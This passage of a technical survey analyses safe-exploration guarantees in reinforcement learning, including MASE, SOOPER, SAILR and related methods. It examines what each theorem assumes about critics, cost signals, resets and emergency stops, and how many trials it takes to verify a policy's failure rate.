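The bounds for CSC, SAILR and ProSh limit the average cost or failure probability of each policy, so an agent can occasionally fail without violating them. MASE (Meta-Algorithm for Safe Exploration) aims to guarantee that, with high probability, no action in any training episode exceeds a safety limit. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) motivates this goal with planetary exploration, where a single violation could be catastrophic. MASE estimates only the cost of the current action, without a critic that predicts long-run risk, and an emergency stop ends the episode when it can't certify any action as safe.

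### A limit on each action

Every action a in state s has a cost g(s, a) between 0 and 1, which the agent does not know in advance. At step h, the cost must not exceed a limit b_h, which the agent knows only once it reaches that step. To cap the total discounted cost of an episode at d, designers set the first limit to d and update it after each step:

b_{h+1} = (b_h − g(s_h, a_h)) / γ

ProSh's budget works in a similar way, but it caps an average over many runs, while this one caps every single run.

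The events that the guarantee prevents depend on which actions are assigned a cost. Suppose that on the ledge path every action in the fallen state costs 1 and all others cost 0. The shortcut then costs 0, so MASE can allow it. If the agent falls, every further action would cost 1, so MASE triggers the emergency stop. The agent never acts in the fallen state, so the run contains a fall but no violation.

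Designers could instead set the cost of the shortcut to the probability of a fall, 0.02. A limit of 0.01 then blocks the shortcut, while a limit of 0.02 permits it and the agent falls in 2% of crossings, again without a violation. The guarantee prevents harm only if the harmful action has a cost above the limit.

### Certified actions and the stop

MASE needs an estimator with two outputs for each action: an estimated cost μ(s, a) and an error margin Γ(s, a). It certifies an action if

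min(1, μ(s, a) + Γ(s, a)) ≤ b_h

When the limit is 0.1 and an action's estimated cost is 0.05, MASE certifies the action if the margin is 0.03 but not if it is 0.06. The agent may take only certified actions. After each step, MASE checks the next state. If no action there is certified, it triggers the emergency stop, which returns the agent to its starting state and begins a new episode.

The action that led to the stop receives a penalty of −c/Γ, where c is a constant and Γ is the smallest margin in the state where the agent stopped. The penalty is therefore smaller when the stop results from uncertainty than when the estimates for that state are precise. As the margins shrink, MASE recalculates the penalties in its recorded data.

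The safety theorem assumes that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true cost lies within μ ± Γ for all states and actions at once. MASE then satisfies the safety limit at every step with at least the same probability. If the agent takes a certified action, the true cost is at most μ + Γ, which is at most the limit. If no action is certified, the agent stops, which is safe by assumption. The theorem lists only the error margin as a premise, but the proof also needs an emergency stop that works from every state.

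Unlike the bounds of SAILR and ProSh, MASE's bound has no factor of 1/(1 − γ). A margin of 0.01 makes the check on each action stricter by at most 0.02. MASE doesn't need to predict the steps that follow, because the agent can leave any situation at any time.

A separate theorem covers reward. If the best policy always stays at least ζ below the limit, the margins are at most ζ/2 everywhere, and the penalty is large enough, then the best policy for the penalized problem is also the best safe policy. With rewards up to 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty must exceed 173 for episodes of 100 steps and about 15,000 for episodes of 500 steps. The value 173 equals SMBPO's total penalty for a failure 100 steps away, since both have to outweigh all the reward the agent could collect before the penalty.

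### What the error margin requires

Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that a valid error margin is very hard to obtain in general, and construct one for two special cases. In one case, the cost is a known function of a weighted sum of known features, and only the weights are unknown. Each measurement then provides information about every action with similar features, including dangerous actions the agent has never tried.

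The other uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates an unknown function from noisy measurements and is less certain further away from them. This version needs known bounds on the measurement noise and on how irregular the cost function is. In Wachi and colleagues' main experiments, the cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard. That is too abrupt for the smooth kernel they use, so no finite bound on its irregularity exists. Their experiments also use a deep Gaussian process, an approximate model with several layers, which the theorem doesn't cover. The printed formula for the margin also appears to be wrong, because it uses the square of the standard expression, which would turn a margin of 0.1 into 0.01.

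The margin must also be valid for all versions of the estimator simultaneously. Suppose MASE updates the estimator after each of 500 episodes, and each version is wrong with probability 0.001. The probability that at least one is wrong can then be as high as 0.5. The Gaussian-process result avoids this problem because it covers all updates at once.

MASE is also hard to start. Before the first measurement, the margin is usually too wide for MASE to certify any action under a limit below 1. The general algorithm has no rule for this case, and an emergency stop would only return the agent to the same starting state. The agent therefore needs earlier data, a few actions known to be safe, or a loose initial limit.

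### A stop that works from any state

The emergency stop must move the agent safely from any state to the starting state in one step. This would be hard for SAILR's corridor robot, which needs 2 units of distance to brake from top speed. If only the step across the edge carries a cost, even a perfect estimator certifies full speed toward the edge as safe until the last moment. Stopping from top speed within 0.05 units would take 40 times the robot's braking power. The penalty discourages the robot from approaching the edge this way again, but only after the first stop has worked.

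Wendl and colleagues call the stop restrictive because it can effectively "stop time" at any state. Their objection is to stopping anywhere rather than to resetting, since SOOPER's own theory also returns the agent to a new starting state after every episode. SAILR has to check whether braking would still succeed from the robot's current position, but MASE assumes that the stop always works.

Wachi and colleagues argue that it is usually better to ensure safety, even if a person has to step in. But they list the emergency stop among the method's main limitations, because human help is expensive when the agent is somewhere dangerous or remote. Their motivating example is a Mars rover, which has nobody nearby to return it to its starting point.

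The premise is more realistic for a slow robot arm on a laboratory bench, with brakes that hold it in place until a technician resets it. It also suits software that proposes actions to an operator before executing them, since a pause does no damage if the operator can take over. It doesn't suit an aircraft in flight or a drug in a patient's body, where the danger continues after the agent stops acting.

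### Stops in the experiments

Wachi and colleagues tested MASE on the goal tasks for the point robot and the car in Safety Gym, the predecessor of the suite used for ProSh. Each unsafe step again has a cost of 1, and the discounted total cost of an episode must not exceed 20. Over five runs, MASE stayed within the limit in every episode. CPO and a method with a Lagrange multiplier exceeded it during training and after convergence. Sauté RL, the approach behind PPO-Saute, exceeded it in some episodes. After convergence, MASE earned less reward than the other methods.

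These results hardly test the estimator. No step can cost more than 1, so MASE certifies every action while the remaining limit is at least 1, whatever the estimator predicts. An algorithm with no estimator that ended the episode once the remaining limit fell below 1 would also never exceed the total limit. The estimator matters only once the remaining limit is below 1, when it can allow the agent to continue with harmless actions.

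MASE stopped 154 of 500 episodes in the point-robot task and 397 of 500 in the car task. It can stop an episode only when the remaining limit is below 1, so each of those episodes already had a discounted cost above 19, which requires at least 21 unsafe steps. Discounting also makes late contact count for less, as it does with late failures in CSC. At γ = 0.99, an agent that avoids the hazards for its first 161 steps can touch one at every later step without exceeding the limit. Avoiding all violations here means that no episode exceeded its limit, but the robots did enter hazards.

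In the last 100 episodes, MASE still triggered the emergency stop 24 times in the point-robot task and 46 times in the car task. Under the reward theorem, the best policy would never trigger it. Wachi and colleagues set the penalty for a stop at −1, which may be too small to discourage stops. They attribute the lower reward to the estimator sometimes being too cautious, which limits exploration.

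The paper also compares MASE with an algorithm that ends the episode immediately *after* a violation. The two learned at a similar rate, but the other algorithm exceeded the limit in most episodes. Another test, on randomly generated 20 × 20 grids, checked the cost of each step separately, which is closer to the goal of safety at every step. When the limit changed over time, MASE had no violations, while SNO-MDP, an earlier algorithm designed for fixed limits, had violations in 87 episodes.

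### Safety by induction from a safe start

An agent doesn't need an emergency stop if it knows where each action leads and never goes anywhere without a safe way back. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, prove safety for such an agent with a simple approach. The environment has a finite number of states, and each state s has an unknown safety value g(s) that must be at least h. Here higher values are safer, and h is a threshold instead of a step number. The agent starts in a set of states known to be safe and takes noisy measurements as it moves.

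The safety value must also be Lipschitz continuous with a known constant L, which means that it changes by at most L per unit of distance. The proof is an induction:

1. All states in the starting set are safe.
2. Suppose all states certified so far are safe. The measurements give each of them a lower bound l(s′) on its safety value.
3. The algorithm certifies a new state s only if a certified state s′ satisfies l(s′) − L · distance(s, s′) ≥ h.
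4. The true value of s is at least g(s′) − L · distance(s, s′), which is at least l(s′) − L · distance(s, s′), and therefore at least h. The new state is safe, and the argument repeats.

The only uncertainty is whether the lower bounds are correct. Murali and colleagues prove that they all hold at once, for every state and every time step, with probability at least 1 − δ, so the agent is safe at every step with at least that probability. In place of MASE's emergency stop, the algorithm requires the agent to be able to reach a new state from the certified set and return from it through certified states.

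The lower bounds come from averaging all measurements within a distance λ of a state. The error margin is Lλ plus a noise term that shrinks with more measurements. The next table applies the formula to the paper's grid experiment settings, with 400 states, L = 0.08, λ = 1, a noise level of 0.04 and δ = 0.05. The last column shows how far the measured average must exceed h to certify a state at distance 1.

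| Measurements nearby | Error margin | Required excess over h |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| unlimited | 0.08 | 0.16 |

With λ fixed, the margin never falls below 0.08, so some safe states remain uncertified however long the agent explores. This mostly reduces reward. The paper's guarantee on return allows a gap of 2/(1 − γ) times the target margin, which is at least 16 at γ = 0.99. The factor 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at that γ, inflates the safety bounds of SAILR and ProSh, but in MASE it appears only in the bound on reward.

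The proof depends heavily on L. If the true constant is 0.2 and the algorithm uses 0.08, it can certify a state whose value is 0.12 below the threshold. Murali and colleagues tested their algorithm on a 40 × 40 map of real Martian terrain, where a state is unsafe if the slope is too steep. They reused the settings from the randomly generated grid, including L. Their algorithm had no violations, and SNO-MDP, which relies on Gaussian processes, had one. They report that their algorithm certified 1,979 safe states and SNO-MDP certified 674. But the map has only 1,600 cells, about a sixth of them unsafe, so 1,979 can't be a simple count of its cells.

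Safety often changes abruptly, for instance where a pedestrian stands on an otherwise empty road. *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations* (Wachi, Wei and Sui, 2021) had already covered this case. Its agent has sensors that report features of the states around it, and a state's safety value is a known increasing function of a weighted sum of these features, where the weights are unknown. Neighboring states can therefore have very different safety values, and the agent can judge a state by its features before entering it. The agent again starts in a safe set, knows where its actions lead and enters a state only if it can return.

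The error margins are valid only once the data vary enough in every feature. In the Safety Gym experiment, the robot got its first 40 measurements from a small test environment with one goal and one hazard. It then reached a reward comparable to CPO's without taking any unsafe actions. MASE later dropped the requirement to know where actions lead and used the emergency stop instead.

### Learning without a reset

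*Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that standard training resets the environment every 100 to 1,000 steps, typically a few seconds to a few minutes of operation. Wachi and colleagues suggest that an agent without an emergency stop could learn to return to its starting state, as Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Leave no Trace*.

In Leave No Trace, the agent learns a task policy and a reset policy that brings it back to an initial state afterwards. If the reset policy earns 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, its undiscounted action value is the probability that a return will succeed. Before taking an action the task policy proposes, the agent checks this value, and if it is below a threshold, the reset policy takes over. The value function thus acts as a safety critic. After a set number of failed returns, a person resets the agent by hand.

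This reduced manual resets in simulation but did not eliminate them. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78%. A robot arm pushing a puck learned a policy as good as the one from standard training, with half the manual resets. A half-cheetah running near a cliff needed about a tenth as many resets and earned more reward. With one value network instead of an ensemble, the pushing task failed.

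Eysenbach and colleagues give no safety theorem. They explain that manual resets remain because the agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset. They also count every manual reset as equally bad, although a broken wine glass is worse than a block pushed out of reach.

Recognizing an irreversible state is itself a problem. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for learning without resets, is based on the claim that learned estimators can't reliably tell permanently stuck states from harmless ones in which nothing moves. According to *When to Ask for Help* (2022), most work on learning without resets assumes that the environment is reversible. Its method instead has a person label visited states as reversible or not.

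Other methods also guarantee that the agent returns to a safe region. *Back to Base* (2025) uses a filter that keeps the agent safe and ends each episode in a safe region from which the next can start. The same learning algorithm without a filter was unsafe in over 99% of episodes. A filter for safety alone was about as safe as the *Back to Base* filter, but it left the agent far from that region.

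*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) proves that each trajectory its algorithm selects returns to the reset region with probability at least 1 − ξ. With ξ = 0.01, the agent could fail to return about five times in 500 trajectories. MASE's theorem assumes the probability of failing to return is zero.

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) proves safety for a single continuous run without resets. The agent knows which states are forbidden but has to learn how the system moves. It starts in a known safe set, such as a region where a drone can hover, and a known controller can keep it there indefinitely. Every plan must avoid the forbidden states and end in the safe set under every motion consistent with a calibrated model. The agent can replan along the way without returning to the safe set, because it always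 has a complete safe plan to fall back on.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters a forbidden state. This guarantee assumes bounded disturbances, since a gust of unlimited strength could push a drone out of any safe set. It also assumes known limits on how irregular the dynamics are. Prajapat and colleagues note that the agent can't discover safe policies disconnected from the ones it already knows, because reaching them could require unsafe behavior.

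## What breaks when each premise is removed

The table lists what six theorems assume: those for CSC, SAILR, SMBPO, ProSh and MASE, and the one that Wendl and colleagues prove for SOOPER. "None" means that the theorem has no premise of that kind.

| Method | Critic accuracy | Data | Cost signal | Model error | Resets | Prior safe policy | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSC | Overestimates risk by a wide margin | Enough episodes to measure the failure rate | Reports every failure | None | After each episode | None | Failure probability of each policy |
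| SAILR | Falls short of the Bellman target by at most σ | None | Designer knows all failure states | None | After each run | Safe from the starting states | Failure probability of each policy |
| SMBPO | Exact solution of the pessimistic problem | None | Designer's rule identifies all failure states | Predictions always include the true next state | None | None | One decision, if a condition holds |
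| ProSh | Largest error is Δ_b | Enough exploration to shrink Δ_b | Reports every cost | None | After each episode | None; learned in training | Expected cost of each policy |
| SOOPER | Follows from the model | None | Known cost function | Plausible models always include the true one | After each episode | Safe under every plausible model | Expected cost in each episode |
| MASE | Error margin valid for every action's cost | Enough to certify a first action | Reports every action's cost | None | Emergency stop from any state | The stop itself | No violation at any step |

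SMBPO's theorem also assumes that every action has exactly one outcome and that an irrecoverable state leads to failure within H* steps.

### How SOOPER's guarantee works

Wendl and colleagues combine a backup policy, as in SAILR, with a calibrated model, as in SMBPO. The backup policy must meet the cost limit d under every model that the agent considers plausible at the start. The algorithm uses the plausible models to compute a pessimistic estimate Q_C(s, a) of the discounted cost of taking action a and then following the backup policy. The agent takes the action its learning policy proposes if

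cost so far + γ^t · Q_C(s, a) < d

and follows the backup policy otherwise. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost is at most d in every training episode.

To make the estimate pessimistic, the algorithm adds λ times the model's uncertainty to the cost of each step, where

λ = C · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √n) · β/w

Here n is the number of state variables, w is the standard deviation of the environment's random noise, and β sets the width of the plausible range. C is the larger of the highest cost and a constant of the statistical model. With γ = 0.99, n = 4, β = 2, w = 0.1 and C = 1, λ is 5,940. A constant uncertainty u then adds 594,000u to the estimated cost of a run. With a limit of 0.01, the agent can't leave the backup policy until u is below about 0.00000002. The factor 1/(1 − γ)² that made CSC's bound useless also appears in SOOPER, where it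 reduces reward instead of safety.

In random environments, the rule can let the expected cost exceed the limit, because it deducts only costs that have already occurred. Suppose the limit is 0.05 on the path with ten ledges, and the model has become almost exact. The first shortcut has an estimated cost of about 0.02, so the agent takes it. If it doesn't fall, the cost so far is still 0, and the rule also allows the next shortcut. An agent that takes all ten has an expected discounted cost of about 0.17, more than three times the limit. ProSh avoids this by deducting the risk the agent has taken, whether or not it fell.

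SOOPER's stated premises are not enough to guarantee its bound. Its accounting is correct if every action has only one possible outcome, but the theorem assumes Gaussian noise. The theorem also requires smooth dynamics and costs, which rules out a sheer drop, but a steep slope would cause the same problem.

SOOPER stayed within its cost limit throughout training on five simulated tasks, using a backup policy trained with the wrong dynamics. Wendl and colleagues also trained it on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tires. Over five runs, it earned roughly twice the backup policy's reward while satisfying the constraint. Like SMBPO, the implementation uses an ensemble of neural networks in place of a calibrated model.

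### A critic that misses the ledge

The following tests use the path with one ledge and an agent that always proposes the shortcut. The discount factor is 0.99, so the shortcut's discounted risk is 0.0198. The failure budget is 0.01, and SAILR's backup policy always takes the detour. For MASE, the designer sets the cost of the shortcut to 0.02 and the limit to 0.01.

Suppose the agent has never visited the ledge, and its critic (or MASE's cost estimator) gives the shortcut a value of 0 with no margin.

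| Method | Limit the designer expects | Bound with the error included | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSC | 0.01 | about 2,800 | Risk of 0.02 |
| SAILR, η = 0 | 0 | 1.98 | Risk of 0.02 |
| ProSh | 0.01 | 3.97 | Risk of 0.02 |
| SOOPER | 0.01 | No term for this error | Risk of 0.02 |
| MASE | No violation | No term for this error | Violation at every crossing |

The expected limit is wrong in every row. The theorems for CSC, SAILR and ProSh remain true because their formulas include the critic's error, but the resulting bounds exceed 1. SOOPER and MASE have no term for this error, so their guarantees are false once it occurs.

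CSC has some protection against this mistake. If its critic stored a separate value for every action, the conservative term would push the value of an action missing from the data up to the cap of 1, and the filter would block the shortcut. But a neural network can still give the ledge a low value if the ledge resembles the harmless places in the data.

### A sample without falls

A critic can also estimate a failure probability of 0 by learning correctly from unlucky data, such as fifty crossings without a fall. CSC's theorem accounts for part of this through its sampling error ζ. If the measured failure rate is 0 and the true rate is 0.02, ζ is 0.02, which adds twice the budget to the bound.

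Bharadhwaj and colleagues write that ζ shrinks as 1/N, where N is the number of samples. The error in a measured failure rate normally shrinks only as 1/√N. For a true rate of 0.02, the standard error is about 0.02 after 50 episodes and 0.002 after 5,000. If it shrank as 1/N, it would be about 0.0002 after 5,000.

For SAILR and ProSh, σ and Δ_b already include the effect of a bad sample, so their bounds are again 1.98 and 3.97.

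A method that relies on stated uncertainty should still have a wide range after fifty clean crossings, because at 95% confidence they rule out only risks above about 0.058. Under a budget of 0.01, that range blocks the shortcut, and the guarantee holds. The agent would need 299 clean crossings to bring the upper end down to 0.01, but the filter prevents it from collecting them. Without the filter, 299 crossings would cause about six falls on average. Too little data therefore reduces the method's reward as long as its ranges include the true risk, and makes its guarantee false if they don't.

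### A fall that nobody reports

If the cost signal never records a fall, every critic learns that the shortcut has zero cost. The agent falls in 2% of episodes, but the recorded failure rate is 0, so the bounds on recorded cost still hold. None of the six formulas has a term for unrecorded failures. In SAILR, SMBPO and SOOPER, the designer defines failure, so the equivalent mistake is to leave the fall out of the list of failure states or the cost function.

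When the signal reports only some falls, the effect depends on how strict the method is. If the signal reports half of all falls and the critic learns that rate exactly, the critic estimates a discounted risk of 0.0099.

- ProSh, with a budget of 0.01, lets the agent take the shortcut every time instead of about half the time. The actual risk is 0.0198.
- SAILR with η = 0 still blocks the shortcut, because its estimated risk is above the detour's. With η = 0.01, it allows the shortcut.
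- CSC's threshold is at most 0.0001 with this budget, so it blocks the shortcut unless the signal misses more than 99% of falls.

CSC's threshold seemed needlessly strict when the signal was reliable, but that strictness helps when the signal is unreliable. However, even a very strict threshold can't protect against a type of harm that never appears in the signal.

### A model that leaves out the fall

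This error affects SMBPO and SOOPER, the two methods whose theorems use a model of the dynamics. SMBPO requires a deterministic environment, so suppose the ledge always gives way but the model predicts only a safe crossing. Let the shortcut earn a reward of 1 per step and the detour 0.9, and let C be 0.106. The agent calculates a value of 100 for the shortcut and 90 for the detour, but the shortcut's true value is about −9.5. Both calculated values meet the theorem's condition, so the theorem would certify the shortcut, and the agent is certain to fall.

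A smaller model error can also break SOOPER's guarantee. Suppose the shortcut's discounted risk is between 0.002 and 0.008 in the plausible models but is actually about 0.02. Under a limit of 0.01, the agent takes the shortcut and exceeds the limit by a factor of about two. A bad model can also make the backup policy dangerous. Suppose every plausible model assumes calm weather, but in wind even the detour leads to a fall in 5% of episodes. SOOPER then moves the agent from the shortcut to a more dangerous route.

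This affects SAILR less. Its bound includes the critic's estimate of the backup policy's risk from the starting state, so if the critic correctly estimates the detour's risk at 0.05, the bound rises by about 0.05. SOOPER's theorem instead assumes that the backup policy meets the limit.

### A fall with no reset

Suppose a fall is final and nobody returns the agent to the start, even after a successful episode. The agent has to continue from wherever it stopped.

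The bounds for CSC, SAILR, ProSh and SOOPER all start from the usual starting states. If the agent instead begins its next run at the rim of the ledge, where it falls with probability 0.5 whatever it does, it can't meet a budget of 0.01. ProSh's theorem doesn't apply, because its condition on the starting budget fails. SAILR's bound, recalculated from the rim, is about 0.5. Even a run that ends safely can leave the agent in a position that the original bound doesn't cover. Wendl and colleagues list learning from a single run without resets as an open problem.

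Removing this premise doesn't affect SMBPO's theorem, because the theorem covers only one decision. SMBPO's agent still can't learn from a final fall.

MASE loses the most, because its proof uses the reset as a safe action. Wachi and colleagues give an example in which the limit is 0.1 and every other available action costs 0.5. The agent can avoid those actions by resetting. Without the reset, it exceeds the limit by 0.4 even if its cost estimates are perfect.

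### Which premises carry the weight

Critic error loosens the bounds of CSC, SAILR and ProSh. Sampling error loosens CSC's further, and a risky backup policy loosens SAILR's. The guarantees can become false if a calibrated range excludes the true value, SOOPER's backup policy exceeds the limit, or MASE's stop doesn't work. If the cost signal for a harm is missing, the bounds remain formally true but don't limit that harm.

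This distinction matters less in practice than in the mathematics, because an error term helps only if someone can quantify it. A designer who doesn't know σ can't calculate that SAILR's bound has risen from 0 to 1.98. If the designer assumes σ = 0, the stated limit is just as wrong as one from a model that leaves out the truth.

The cost signal is the most basic premise because all six theorems depend on it and no formula allows for its errors. The next most basic is a warning about the ledge before the agent crosses it, which can come from an accurate critic, a calibrated model or a valid margin. A backup policy or a stop can keep the agent safe only if the agent knows when to use it. If SAILR's critic gives the ledge a value of 0, even a perfectly safe backup policy never takes over. Similarly, MASE stops only when its estimator certifies no action as safe.

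Data matter mainly because they affect the accuracy of these estimates. Resets do not change the risk of a single crossing, but they determine whether a per-episode limit is still meaningful in the next episode.

### Safety knowledge from outside the training run

The tests suggest that every useful bound needs safety knowledge from somewhere other than the agent's own experience. For example, the ledge could be harmless in one environment and have a risk of 0.02 in another. Until the first fall, both environments produce the same observations, so an algorithm with no other information has to make the same choices in both.

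Suppose the algorithm crosses the harmless ledge N times during training. On the dangerous ledge, the probability that it falls at least once is then

1 − 0.98^N

The chance of at least one fall is 0.64 for 50 crossings and more than 0.9999 for 500. If the algorithm must keep the chance of any fall during training to at most 0.05, the agent can cross only twice, even where the ledge is harmless. If the ledge in the second environment instead always gives way, even one crossing violates the guarantee. Collecting more data from safe crossings doesn't help, because the agent has to risk a fall to get each one.

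The six theorems get the missing knowledge from different assumptions. SAILR and SOOPER start with a backup policy, and MASE starts with a stop action and a valid error margin. Thomas and colleagues require a designer who can identify failure states and a model that is correct about them in advance. ProSh and CSC instead assume a property of the critic that the agent can't obtain from safe crossings alone. Wachi and colleagues note that if the cost function has no regularity, the agent can't infer which decisions are safe.

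Regularity lets an agent use data from one state to predict what happens in another. A robot that has tilted by 10, 20 and 30 degrees may be able to predict, without falling, what happens at 60, but only if the physics doesn't change abruptly between 30 and 60, which the recorded tilts can't establish. Likewise, an agent can respond in time to a floor that creaks before it breaks, provided it already knows that creaking comes before breaking.

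CSC's conservative term instead treats unfamiliar actions as dangerous. This requires no knowledge of the ledge, but it does require a safe alternative. At the start of training, the detour is unfamiliar too. If the critic gives both routes a value of 1, the filter rejects both, and the agent has to choose one with no guidance from the critic.

### Bounds that allow some failures

An agent can do without some of this knowledge if it is allowed to fail. In a deterministic environment with a finite number of states and actions, it can try every action once and never repeat one that caused a failure. Thomas and colleagues remark that determinism makes safety "essentially trivial" in such problems. With ten ledges that always give way, the agent falls at most ten times if someone resets it after each fall. It needs a reliable cost signal but no backup policy or model.

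The same rule works when failures are random, as *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* showed for slot machines, but it becomes more wasteful. On a ledge with a 0.02 chance of falling per crossing, the agent crosses 50 times on average before its first fall and then never crosses again. With a risk budget of 0.03, it would be giving up a shortcut it was allowed to use. The number of falls also grows with the number of dangerous options, so the rule works only for a finite list of them.

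A limit on average risk lets an agent explore more carefully by starting with pessimistic risk estimates, an approach that would suit ProSh. An agent that knows only that the detour is safe assumes the shortcut always leads to a fall and takes it in 1% of episodes, so the probability of failure per episode is at most 0.01 whatever the true risk is. If the ledge always gives way, the agent learns this from one fall, which happens after 100 episodes on average.

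This is an exception to the claim that the agent must know the risk of the ledge in advance. The agent still needs to know one safe route, and not knowing the other risks makes learning slower and leaves a limited chance of falling. An every-step guarantee allows far less exploration. With a total risk allowance of 0.05 for all of training, the agent could take a completely unknown shortcut in only 5 of every 100 training runs, once in each.

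Regret bounds formalize this exchange by limiting the total loss over training instead of the loss at each step. Bharadhwaj and colleagues compare their square-root bound on total failures to a regret bound. CSC needs no backup policy for this bound, but the proof depends on the critic's large overestimate, so the result doesn't establish that data alone are enough.

SOOPER's regret theorem guarantees that no episode exceeds the cost limit. It also bounds the total reward lost over N episodes, relative to the best safe policy, by a term on the order of Γ^(7/2) · √N, where Γ measures how much the data could reveal about the dynamics. Γ grows with N, and the bound implies that the average reward lost per episode approaches zero only if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7), which is only about 3.7 after 10,000 episodes. The bound is therefore mostly informative about very long training, and it requires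 a safe backup policy from the first episode.

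## Which premises can be checked, and how

An engineer can rely on these theorems only as far as their premises hold on the actual machine. Testing can reveal more about some premises than others.

| Premise | Needed by | Available evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The cost signal reports the listed failures | All six | Provoke each failure and read the signal |
| The reset or stop works | All except SMBPO | Trigger it |
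| A fixed policy's failure rate from its starting states | SAILR and SOOPER (backup policy), CSC (current policy) | Repeated trials, with a stated confidence |
| Largest critic error | SAILR, ProSh | No finite sample is enough by itself |
| Lipschitz constant or kernel norm | SOOPER, MASE | No finite sample is enough by itself |
| Model or error margin valid everywhere | SMBPO, SOOPER, MASE | No finite sample is enough by itself |

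The kernel norm is a number for how irregular a function is, measured against the kernel of a Gaussian process.

### Direct checks

An engineer can check the cost signal by tipping the robot over or driving it into a wall at low speed and seeing whether the signal registers it. A few trials are enough for a simple contact switch. The neural network that detected collisions in the Recovery RL experiments needs a larger test, because it could work most of the time and still miss some. If it detects all of 300 staged collisions, its miss rate for similar collisions is at most about 1%, at 95% confidence. These tests don't cover kinds of harm that are missing from the designer's list.

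Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, point out that the cost signals in their simulators have no noise, while real ones may be wrong. They suggest judging a state by the total cost expected after it, which makes a single wrong signal matter less but helps only with random errors.

A reset is easy to trigger and watch, but MASE needs a stop that works in every state, and nobody can test every state. Testing only the worst case can be enough if the engineer knows from physics which case that is. For example, if lower speeds and lighter loads always shorten a robot arm's stopping distance, tests showing that it stops safely at its highest speed with its heaviest load also cover those cases.

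### How many trials a fixed policy needs

If a policy fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest risk that a clean record leaves open at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Checking a limit of 0.001 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A failure during the test doesn't rule out the limit, but it makes the test longer.

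| Limit on the risk | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 0.0001 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

This is affordable for many machines. If a braking test takes ten seconds including the reset, 3,000 of them take about eight hours.

A policy has to be much safer than the limit to pass reliably. With a true risk of 0.0005, half the limit, it gets through 3,000 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. The engineer also has to fix the number of trials in advance, because a policy with a risk of 0.001 has a 5% chance of passing each attempt and will eventually pass if the engineer restarts the test after every failure.

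*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) applies similar reasoning to a learned safety policy that starts from randomly drawn states. For k failures in N runs, it gives a failure level of (k + 1)/(N + 1), which is 0.00033 for 3,000 runs without a failure. That is a third of the limit above because it averages over all the test series the engineer could have drawn. For one particular series, the level follows a Beta distribution whose 95% point for these numbers is again about 0.001.

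### Why a passed test expires

The limit of 0.001 applies only to one policy, one distribution of starting states and one environment. Training changes the policy, so each new version needs its own test. Testing 500 versions with 3,000 trials each takes 1.5 million trials. To be 95% confident in all 500 limits at once, the engineer can allow each test an error probability of only 0.0001. That raises the number to about 9,200 trials per version, or 4.6 million in total, and each trial exposes the machine to a policy that may be unsafe.

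A backup policy avoids this problem because it stays the same throughout training, but it takes over wherever the learner is. In SAILR's corridor, 3,000 successful stops from a slow start don't show whether the policy can stop a robot that is 1 unit from the edge at top speed. In SAILR's bound, trials can test the backup policy's risk from the usual starting states, but they can't test σ, which accounts for the risk from all other states. SOOPER's premise also includes a condition on the backup policy's expected cost in every state, which those trials can't test either.

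A small change in the starting states can greatly increase the risk. Suppose 1 in 10,000 episodes starts at the rim of the ledge, where the agent falls with probability 0.5, and all other starts are harmless. The risk per episode is then 0.00005, and 3,000 trials will probably include no start at the rim. If 1 in 10 episodes later starts there, the risk rises to 0.05. In general, if no starting state becomes more than k times as likely as before, the risk grows by at most a factor of k. Here k is 1,000, so a limit of 0.001 on the original risk becomes a limit of 1 on the new risk.

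Some algorithms account for sampling error during training. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) estimates a policy's expected cost from short stretches of many parallel episodes. It bounds the sampling error with a one-sided empirical Bernstein inequality, which also works for costs other than 0 and 1. Its theorem requires the estimate to stay below the cost limit by a margin. In a standard form of this inequality, n cost-free trials give an upper bound of about 8.6/n instead of 3/n. The method assumes that the data include every time step of an episode, which a program can check by counting. The estimate describes the policy that produced the data, so each update requires new data.

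### What the Bellman error hides

The largest critic error is a maximum over all states and actions, so a critic can be exact at a million tested pairs and wrong by any amount at the next one, unless some further assumption connects them. According to Fujimoto and colleagues, no measure of a critic's accuracy works in all cases if it uses only a finite data set collected by a different policy.

The usual substitute is the Bellman error, which an algorithm can estimate without knowing the true risk. Let Δ be the critic's value minus the true value. Then

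Bellman error(s, a) = Δ(s, a) − γ · E[Δ(s′, a′)]

If the critic's estimate is 0.05 too low in a state and in all the states that follow it, the Bellman error at γ = 0.99 is only 0.0005 in size, because the errors in its two terms almost cancel. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that an average Bellman error of 1 can occur with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. In a test on a single recorded run of the half-cheetah, they found critics near both ends of this range.

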